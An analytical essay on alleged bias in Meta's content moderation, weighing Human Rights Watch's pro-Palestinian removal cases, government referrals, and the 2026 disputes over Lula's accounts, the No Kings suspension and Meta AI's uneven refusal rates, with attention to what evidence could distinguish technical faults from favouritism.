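Calcalist first objects that the reports were self-selected, since people whose posts praised murder had little reason to send them in. Human Rights Watch rejected only 235 reports, or 18%, whereas Calcalist thinks that far more than 18% of everything Meta removes breaks the rules. That is very likely true, so nobody can use the collection to estimate how often Meta's removals were wrong. But Human Rights Watch did not offer such an estimate, and Meta's many correct removals do not justify the wrongful ones.

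The newspaper also points out that the collection gives no total number of posts to compare the removals with. Far more people support the Palestinians online, it argues, so they will have more posts removed even if Meta treats both sides alike. Many Israelis see Human Rights Watch as hostile to their country and would not write to it. The group published its call in English and Arabic on Instagram, X and TikTok, but in Hebrew only on X, which few Israelis use. It did not publish the call on Facebook. Human Rights Watch confirms in a footnote that the Hebrew call appeared only on X, although its main description of the method lists the three languages and the three platforms together.

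The imbalance between the two sides in a collection like this depends on three ratios:

Ratio of cases = ratio of posts × ratio of wrongful removal rates × ratio of reporting rates

The reporting rate is the share of people with a wrongly removed post who see the call for reports and respond. Suppose Meta wrongly removed the same share of posts by supporters of Palestine and supporters of Israel, but supporters of Palestine wrote ten times as many posts and were a hundred times as likely to report a removal. The collection would then contain 1,000 pro-Palestinian cases for every pro-Israeli one.

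The Hebrew call alone can't explain a hundredfold difference in reporting, because nearly all the accepted cases were in English, and supporters of Israel in the United States or Britain could have seen the English call on all three platforms. Distrust of the group probably mattered more. Still, nobody knows the real ratios, so 1,049 to one does not measure how unequally Meta treated the two sides.

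Human Rights Watch also states several times that its cases do not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship, and that the trends it found apply only within the collection. Its press release, Human Rights Watch's *Meta* (2023), repeats that the cases are not necessarily representative. Yet the group calls the censorship "systemic and global". The cases support this description if "systemic" means that the same kinds of mistake kept recurring in many countries, but they do not show that Meta removed an unusually large share of pro-Palestinian posts, or a larger share of them than of pro-Israeli posts.

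Calcalist also disputes some of Human Rights Watch's judgements about individual posts. It says many people understand "From the river to the sea" as a call for genocide against Israelis, and complains that the group did not publish the wording of most posts about Hamas. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the researchers distinguished a neutral mention from support. The dispute over the slogan does not justify the removals in question, because Meta took those comments down as spam, not as incitement.

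Calcalist agrees that Meta clearly had no justification for removing phrases such as "ceasefire now" or comments containing only a Palestinian flag. It says there is considerable evidence of similar mistakes affecting pro-Israeli posts, but gives no examples. Showing that Meta treated Palestinian users differently requires other evidence, such as the lower threshold it set for their comments in October 2023.

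### Requests from governments

Governments can invoke national law to get a post blocked in their own country, or they can report that it breaks the platform's rules. If the platform agrees, it removes the post worldwide, and the user does not learn that a government was involved. Human Rights Watch calls the offices that send these reports internet referral units.

Israel's referrals come from the Cyber Unit in the State Attorney's Office. In 2021 it sent platforms 5,990 requests, about 90% of them to Facebook and Instagram, and the platforms complied with 82%. If Meta complied at that rate, it acted on about 4,400. That year Meta reported restricting only 291 posts or accounts in Israel under local law, so its published count would have left out most of what it did at the government's request.

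Israeli requests to remove posts rose sharply after the October 2023 attack. By mid-November the authorities had sent platforms 9,500 requests, nearly 60% of them to Meta, and an Israeli official said platforms complied with 94% of the requests. A rate that high could mean that platforms defer to the government, or that the authorities mostly reported genuine incitement and videos of the attack. Determining which would require reading the posts, which neither Meta nor Israel has published.

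Meta (2025) denies that it takes posts down simply because a government asks. It says it first checks whether a post breaks its policies and, if not, carries out a legal review and then considers human rights. But the policy check offers little protection when the policy is too broad. Under the rules in force in 2023, a reviewer who found "shaheed" next to a listed name in a referred post would have had to remove the post.

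Referrals can also cause unequal treatment even when every removal is correct. Suppose two communities each write 10,000 posts that break the rules, and a platform finds and removes 4,000 from each. If a government reports another 3,000 from one community and the platform removes them all, that community loses 70% of its rule-breaking posts while the other loses 40%.

This many requests cannot directly explain much of the over-removal that users complained about. Nearly 60% of 9,500 requests over five and a half weeks is about 150 a day, while Meta removes millions of posts daily. A single request could have a much larger effect if Meta added the picture or video to a matching bank and removed every copy, but Meta has not said how often it does this.

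The 1,050 cases cannot show whether a government request caused any particular removal, because Meta does not tell users when one did. In 2021 the company agreed to notify affected users and to publish the number of government requests. Human Rights Watch found no meaningful progress two years later, and in December 2025 Meta still listed publication of the figures as unfinished. In October 2024, campaigners again asked Meta, in ARTICLE 19's joint letter *Israel and Palestine*, to tell users about government requests and to let them ask for a human review. Similar questions arise in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act allows police forces to become "trusted flaggers" and requires platforms to handle trusted flaggers' reports of illegal content first.

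### Palestinian and American complaints

7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, has documented for years how Meta's moderation affects Palestinians. Human Rights Watch describes its cases as consistent with that work, but the two sets of evidence are not independent. Human Rights Watch consulted 7amleh during its research, and the same user can send a complaint to both groups.

7amleh also monitors posts that Meta leaves up. In a report on Meta's conduct during the war in Gaza, it accuses the company of ignoring incitement in Hebrew and profiting from it through advertising, and calls for better Hebrew classifiers. BSR had also found that Meta removed too few Hebrew posts. But because 7amleh looks for wrongful removals of Palestinian posts and for Hebrew incitement, it will find few examples of the reverse, such as innocent Hebrew posts that Meta deleted. Comparing its two collections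 would therefore exaggerate any difference in treatment.

Complaints have been useful for asking Meta specific questions. In 7amleh's *Civil society statement in response to Meta's letter*, campaigners objected that Meta had changed its default settings to limit who could comment on public posts, which restricted comments that broke no rule. Meta said it had lifted "most" of its temporary wartime measures. The campaigners replied that it had offered no clear evidence of this and that they did not know which measures remained. Meta could answer by publishing a dated list of the measures, whether or not the complaints were representative.

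In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) invited accounts of "tech censorship", a grievance American conservatives had voiced since at least 2016. The evidence it collected has the same weakness as the Human Rights Watch collection. A conservative who had lost a post about vaccines had good reason to write to the FTC, but a liberal who distrusted the Trump administration had little, just as an Israeli who distrusted Human Rights Watch had little reason to send it an account.

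Readers could conclude that platforms mainly silence the American right if they read only the submissions to the FTC, or supporters of Palestine if they read only the Human Rights Watch cases. Many of the individual complaints in both collections could be justified.

In *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, a comment for the US think tank R Street Institute, Purnell challenged the inquiry's premise. Purnell argued that most of what platforms remove is spam or explicit material, and that conservatives' greater reliance on low-rated news sources may explain why moderators acted against them more often. But platforms could still treat political posts unfairly even if those posts make up a small share of removals.

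Purnell also took possible bias seriously, citing a 2023 Harvard survey in which 90% of misinformation experts leaned left. If such experts decide which posts are false, their politics could affect both the removals and the studies used to check them. Haimson's coding could be biased in the same way. Researchers could address this by having liberals and conservatives classify the same posts without knowing who wrote them.

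Unlike advocacy groups and academics, the FTC can legally compel companies to hand over records. If its staff obtained the removed posts, the rule cited for each, and a comparable sample of posts that stayed up, they could test whether platforms treated similar posts from the left and right the same way. Public submissions could help them decide which rules and dates to examine first.

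## Restrictions on political accounts in the 2026 elections

In October 2026 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court ordered Meta to explain itself after President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused the company of restricting his accounts and advertising while favouring his challenger, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta admitted several errors but blamed technical faults. It gave a similar explanation that month for suspending the main Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Donald Trump.

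Meta did not accuse either Lula or No Kings of hateful speech. It blamed automated systems that detect fraud, spam or threats to its network. Several of the faults in Brazil made a candidate harder to find or a post harder to share, without removing anything. Both sides agree that most of these incidents happened but disagree about why.

### Lula's accounts and advertising

On 23 September, before the first round of voting, Meta disabled the Lula campaign's advertising account for just over an hour. *Meta admite falhas em conta de Lula e nega interferência nas eleições* (Abrão, 2026) reports the company's explanation. Under an agreement with the federal government's lawyers, Meta was running an automated sweep for fraudulent advertisements that pose as government programmes. Meta said the software wrongly flagged a genuine campaign advertisement as one of these, then wrongly classified earlier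 restrictions on the account as serious violations and blocked the whole account. Meta reversed the decision on appeal and pointed out that the agreement had warned of such mistakes.

Lula's own government had therefore wanted the filter that blocked his account. The filter was probably more likely to wrongly block him than his rival, because a sitting president has more reason to advertise government programmes. That would make it biased against Lula, though unintentionally.

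Meta's checks on political advertising also missed real violations. In August, Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) described an experiment in which Facebook accepted more than half of the test advertisements containing false claims about the election.

Lula's campaign went to the electoral court on 10 October. *Meta employees said Lula's accounts were hindered during Brazil election, Folha reports* (Reuters, 2026) lists his party's complaints about posts with no share button, reduced reach, and stories that had no sound or played too fast. The campaign also said it could not pay to promote its Instagram posts for nearly 24 hours (Williams, 2026, *Brazil, Meta fined 1.2 million*). *Novos documentos internos da Meta registram falhas no perfil de Lula* (Dias, 2026) describes further faults recorded in internal Meta documents that journalists at the Brazilian newsletter CTRL+Z obtained.

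| Problem | Date | Explanation from Meta or its records |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising account disabled | 23 September | Anti-fraud software misread an advertisement |
| Profile missing from searches for "Lula" | 6–10 October, and again on 20 October | A search rule required at least five matching characters |
| Campaign unable to promote Instagram posts | 9–10 October | Global failure |
| Meta's chatbot made campaign posters for Flávio Bolsonaro | 14 October | A gap in the filter on candidates' names |
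| Comments missing from Lula's posts | 15–19 October | Two faults fixed, one setting unexplained |
| Lula's videos cut to six seconds when shared in stories | 16 October | None |

The unexplained setting was a "custom filter" on comments. People who run an account can set such filters themselves, so the campaign could have set this one.

The campaign also complained about Meta's automatic translation. Wallace reported in Fortune that the software had translated comments such as "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") as "Flávio future president!!", which turned attacks on Bolsonaro into support. But the translation was into English, and most Brazilian voters would have read the original.

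### What the internal messages add

On 16 October the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported on messages between Meta employees. According to Reuters, the employees acknowledged that restrictions had hurt Lula's Instagram accounts and that the platform had recommended Bolsonaro's profile and WhatsApp channel. Brasil de Fato's *Meta reconhece, em mensagens internas, prejuízo a Lula* (2026) reports that Instagram had wrongly suggested Bolsonaro's profile in searches and the restrictions had hindered promotion of Lula's posts.

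These messages are strong evidence that the harm was real, because the employees could see Meta's systems and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the company's mistakes to one another. They are much weaker evidence of a motive, since none of the published accounts describes an instruction to help Bolsonaro, and Folha wrote in its headline that engineers spoke of technical faults.

The records that CTRL+Z obtained also raise a concern about how quickly Meta repaired the faults. An internal report of 19 October listed at least six unresolved high-priority problems with Lula's account, and staff reported more trouble with search and advertising over the next two days. Employees knew that the faults could break electoral law and worried about fines. One told the journalists that Meta had not treated the problems urgently enough. A company can cause a fault by accident and still be biased in how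 quickly it repairs it.

Meta denied any bias in a public statement on 16 October, saying that it takes no side in elections and that its systems do not rank or distribute posts by political ideology. It told the technology site Tecmundo that, to comply with electoral rules, it does not recommend candidates' accounts in search. That policy would apply equally to both candidates, but it does not explain why Instagram suggested Bolsonaro's profile.

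### The court's orders and the fine

Meta first said that the faults were not limited to Brazil or to specific accounts (Estado de Minas, 2026, *Meta nega interferência eleitoral após acusações da campanha de Lula*). The court gave the company 48 hours to provide details. On 15 October Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta not to limit the reach of either candidate's political content without justification, and to stop its chatbot, Meta AI, from favouring either one. The fine for disobeying was set at 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. A majority of the full court backed the order the next day (Kusumoto, 2026, *TSE forma maioria para determinar que Meta não interfira em conteúdo*).

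On 19 October the court called Meta's answer insufficient and gave it 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. The court also raised the daily fine to 1 million reais. Meta replied with a list of 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours. Meta had restored Lula's advertising account in less than two hours in September, so the promise would not have shortened that outage.

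Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. If the campaign could document comparable faults, Meta's explanation would become more plausible. But the campaign has been accused of benefiting from Meta's errors, so it has an obvious interest in presenting itself as a victim of them.

Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of the valid votes. On 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.3 million, for three days at the lower daily rate and six at the higher one. According to Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens*, Bellizze's reasons were that Meta had answered late and incompletely, replaced the court's deadlines with its own, submitted reports in English and made statements too general to check.

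Macia's fuller account makes clear that the court fined Meta for disobeying its orders. The court had told Meta to prove that it treated the candidates equally, and Meta failed to do so, but that does not prove it favoured Bolsonaro. ABC Color's *La justicia de Brasil condena a Meta por dar trato desigual* (2026) instead called the fine a penalty for treating the candidates unequally, and O Dia's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisões nas eleições* (2026) quoted Bellizze's view that Meta had not ensured equal treatment.

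Bellizze wrote that he could not conclude that Meta had deliberately tried to tilt the election, because that would require "robust proof" of intent, produced in a different kind of proceeding. The court therefore rejected the Lula campaign's requests to punish Meta for contempt and fine it 10 million reais. The 7.5 million reais that Meta was fined goes to the public fund for political parties rather than to Lula's party, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026).

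Federal prosecutors opened a separate inquiry into account takedowns on 14 October and filed a civil suit against Meta a week later. Between those dates, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula sugere ao MPF ação contra a Meta* (2026) reported that Lula's government had suggested that the prosecutors sue Meta over its lack of transparency about moderation. Meta could cite that suggestion as a sign of political pressure, though the prosecutors' inquiry had already begun.

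### No Kings and a Florida candidate

On 17 October, No Kings held thousands of events across the United States, focused on early voting in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta took the coalition's Instagram account offline for about 90 minutes. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that No Kings could not post again until after 5 p.m. The campaign group Common Cause accused Meta of corporate censorship.

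Meta called the suspension an error and gave two explanations. Just after 6 p.m., its spokesman Andy Stone said that accounts that post, share or comment very frequently can trigger automated systems. The next day he said that Meta's network security systems had detected a tool based on Anthropic's Claude that was reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts. The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) reports that the tool was roughly four times as fast as a person browsing normally.

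The first explanation is about writing too much and the second about reading too fast. Stone may have guessed on the first day and learned more overnight. But people who had just heard one confident explanation had little reason to trust a different one, especially since Meta published no logs to support either.

Both explanations describe rules that can affect campaigners more than other users, even if the platform has no political motive. Several people often share an organisation's account. If four staff browse and reply through one account, it may be four times as active as an account with one user, and it will be busiest on the day of a protest. A security system tuned to ordinary users could therefore suspend a campaign's account when losing it would do the most damage.

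The coalition also said it had heard from people who could not see posts about #NoKings and early voting on Meta's platforms. The suspension would explain why the coalition's own posts had disappeared, but not why other people's had. These reports have the same weaknesses as any collection of complaints, and nobody has published a comparison with other hashtags from that day.

A candidate for the US Senate in Florida also accused Meta of interference after it took down the candidate's page. Meta again blamed an automated error. Checking for partisan treatment would require knowing whether the same system had flagged the opponent's page or those of candidates in other states.

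### Cross-check and the Oversight Board

On 20 October the Oversight Board's co-chairs criticised Meta over both Brazil and No Kings. They said Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the No Kings error, and asked why the coalition's accounts were not in the company's cross-check programme. Cross-check gives selected accounts, including those of important civic organisations, an extra human review before Meta acts against them. The Board also thought Meta should have escalated the action against Lula's advertising accounts to an internal team of experts.

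Unlike the two-hour review that Meta promised the Brazilian campaigns, cross-check happens before a restriction takes effect. That difference is decisive for an organisation with one crucial day. If Meta had started a review when the No Kings account went down and taken the full two hours, the account would have been offline for longer than it was.

But putting No Kings on the cross-check list might not have been enough. It would have helped only if Meta's network security system had to consult the list before suspending an account, and the Board's statement does not make clear whether it must. Security systems act quickly because someone who has hijacked an account can do a lot of harm while a reviewer decides.

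Cross-check also makes moderation less equal. A famous coalition gets a second review before it loses its account, while a local group that organises the same protest has to appeal afterwards. Meta must decide which organisations count as important, and a list that included more groups from one political camp would bias moderation. Meta could check for this by comparing how many groups from each camp are on the list with how many applied or qualified.

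The Board again asked Meta, as it had after Brazil's 2022 election, to publish measures of how well the company protects elections. Meta often reports how many advertisements it has stored or accounts it has removed, but those totals do not show how many legitimate campaigns it restricted or for how long.

### Telling a fault from favouritism

Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's claim that they were technical. This argument weakens the claim of a global failure, because a fault that stopped advertisers everywhere from promoting posts should have stopped Bolsonaro's campaign too. Meta could show that it did with a list of the affected accounts.

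It works less well against faults that depend on a candidate's name. A rule that requires five matching characters will always fail for "Lula", which has four letters, and always work for "Flávio", which has six, so a technical rule can have a one-sided effect. A security consultant quoted by Dias found it absurd that a company able to aim advertisements so precisely could not find the president by name, and saw signs of deliberate interference. But a company can have excellent advertising software and a badly written search rule. It is harder for Meta to explain why an employee reported the same problem on 20 October, after colleagues had said it was fixed.

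The figures for Meta AI raise the same difficulty. Meta told the court that the chatbot had refused 24.7% of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro, but 98.1% of requests related to Lula. Meta says it meant to block requests that clearly named either candidate. Its filter recognised "Lula" and "Flávio Bolsonaro", but often missed a common first name, such as "Flávio" or "Luiz", followed by the candidate's ballot number. Brazilians usually call the president Lula, rarely Luiz, but many call his rival Flávio. If three-quarters of the requests for Bolsonaro used only his first name and number, and 2% of those for Lula did, this difference alone would produce roughly the refusal rates Meta reported.

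Under Meta's policy, then, the mistake was that it allowed too many requests for Bolsonaro, not that it refused too many for Lula. Meta says it closed the gap the same day. Bellizze accepted that Meta had narrowed the gap but found that it had not proved it treated the two identically.

The internal report of 19 October listed only problems with Lula's account, so it does not show whether Bolsonaro had just as many. If six unrelated faults were each equally likely to affect either candidate, all six would affect Lula only one time in 64, but applying this calculation would require a list that covered both accounts. The faults may also have been related, for example if one wrong setting on Lula's account caused several of them.

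Four kinds of evidence would help to separate an accident from partisan treatment:

- a list of every account that each fault affected, including the rival's
- the history of each rule or setting, with who changed it, when and for what stated reason
- the time Meta took to repair similar faults for other large accounts
- tests that change only the name, such as translating "Lula futuro presidiário!!" as well as the sentence about Flávio

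The history of changes would be the most useful evidence. Favouritism is an unlikely explanation if an engineer wrote the five-character rule years ago to speed up searches, but a likely one if someone introduced it in September 2026 and exempted Bolsonaro. A name test can show unequal treatment but not the motive for it. For example, translation software might handle the two sentences differently merely because its training text reflects Lula's imprisonment in 2018 and 2019.

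To find a pattern across a whole election, Meta would have to count wrongful restrictions on all candidates. Suppose two parties have the same number of candidates, who use Meta's platforms in the same way, and Meta wrongly restricts 12 from one party and four from the other. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 13. The three cases reported in October are far too few to show a pattern, and they made headlines because the accounts were prominent. The parties' behaviour may also differ, as with Twitter's suspensions of Trump and Biden supporters.

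Lula's campaign has not produced this evidence because it can see only its own accounts. It can photograph a missing share button, but it cannot tell what caused the problem or whether Bolsonaro's staff had it too. The court has now let the campaign read the documents Meta submitted to show compliance, some of them only at the court's offices and without copying them. The technical documents about Meta's algorithms, which the company offered as evidence of equal treatment, remain secret to protect its business.

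Meta has the logs, but it has reasons to keep them private even if it is innocent. Details of its fraud and security systems would help people evade them, and a record of careless mistakes would embarrass Meta and help the prosecutors suing it. The fine gave Meta little reason to disclose the logs, since it earns as much revenue in under four minutes. An independent expert could examine them under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the conclusions. In the No Kings case, the public has only Stone's two statements and the coalition's account of what it saw.
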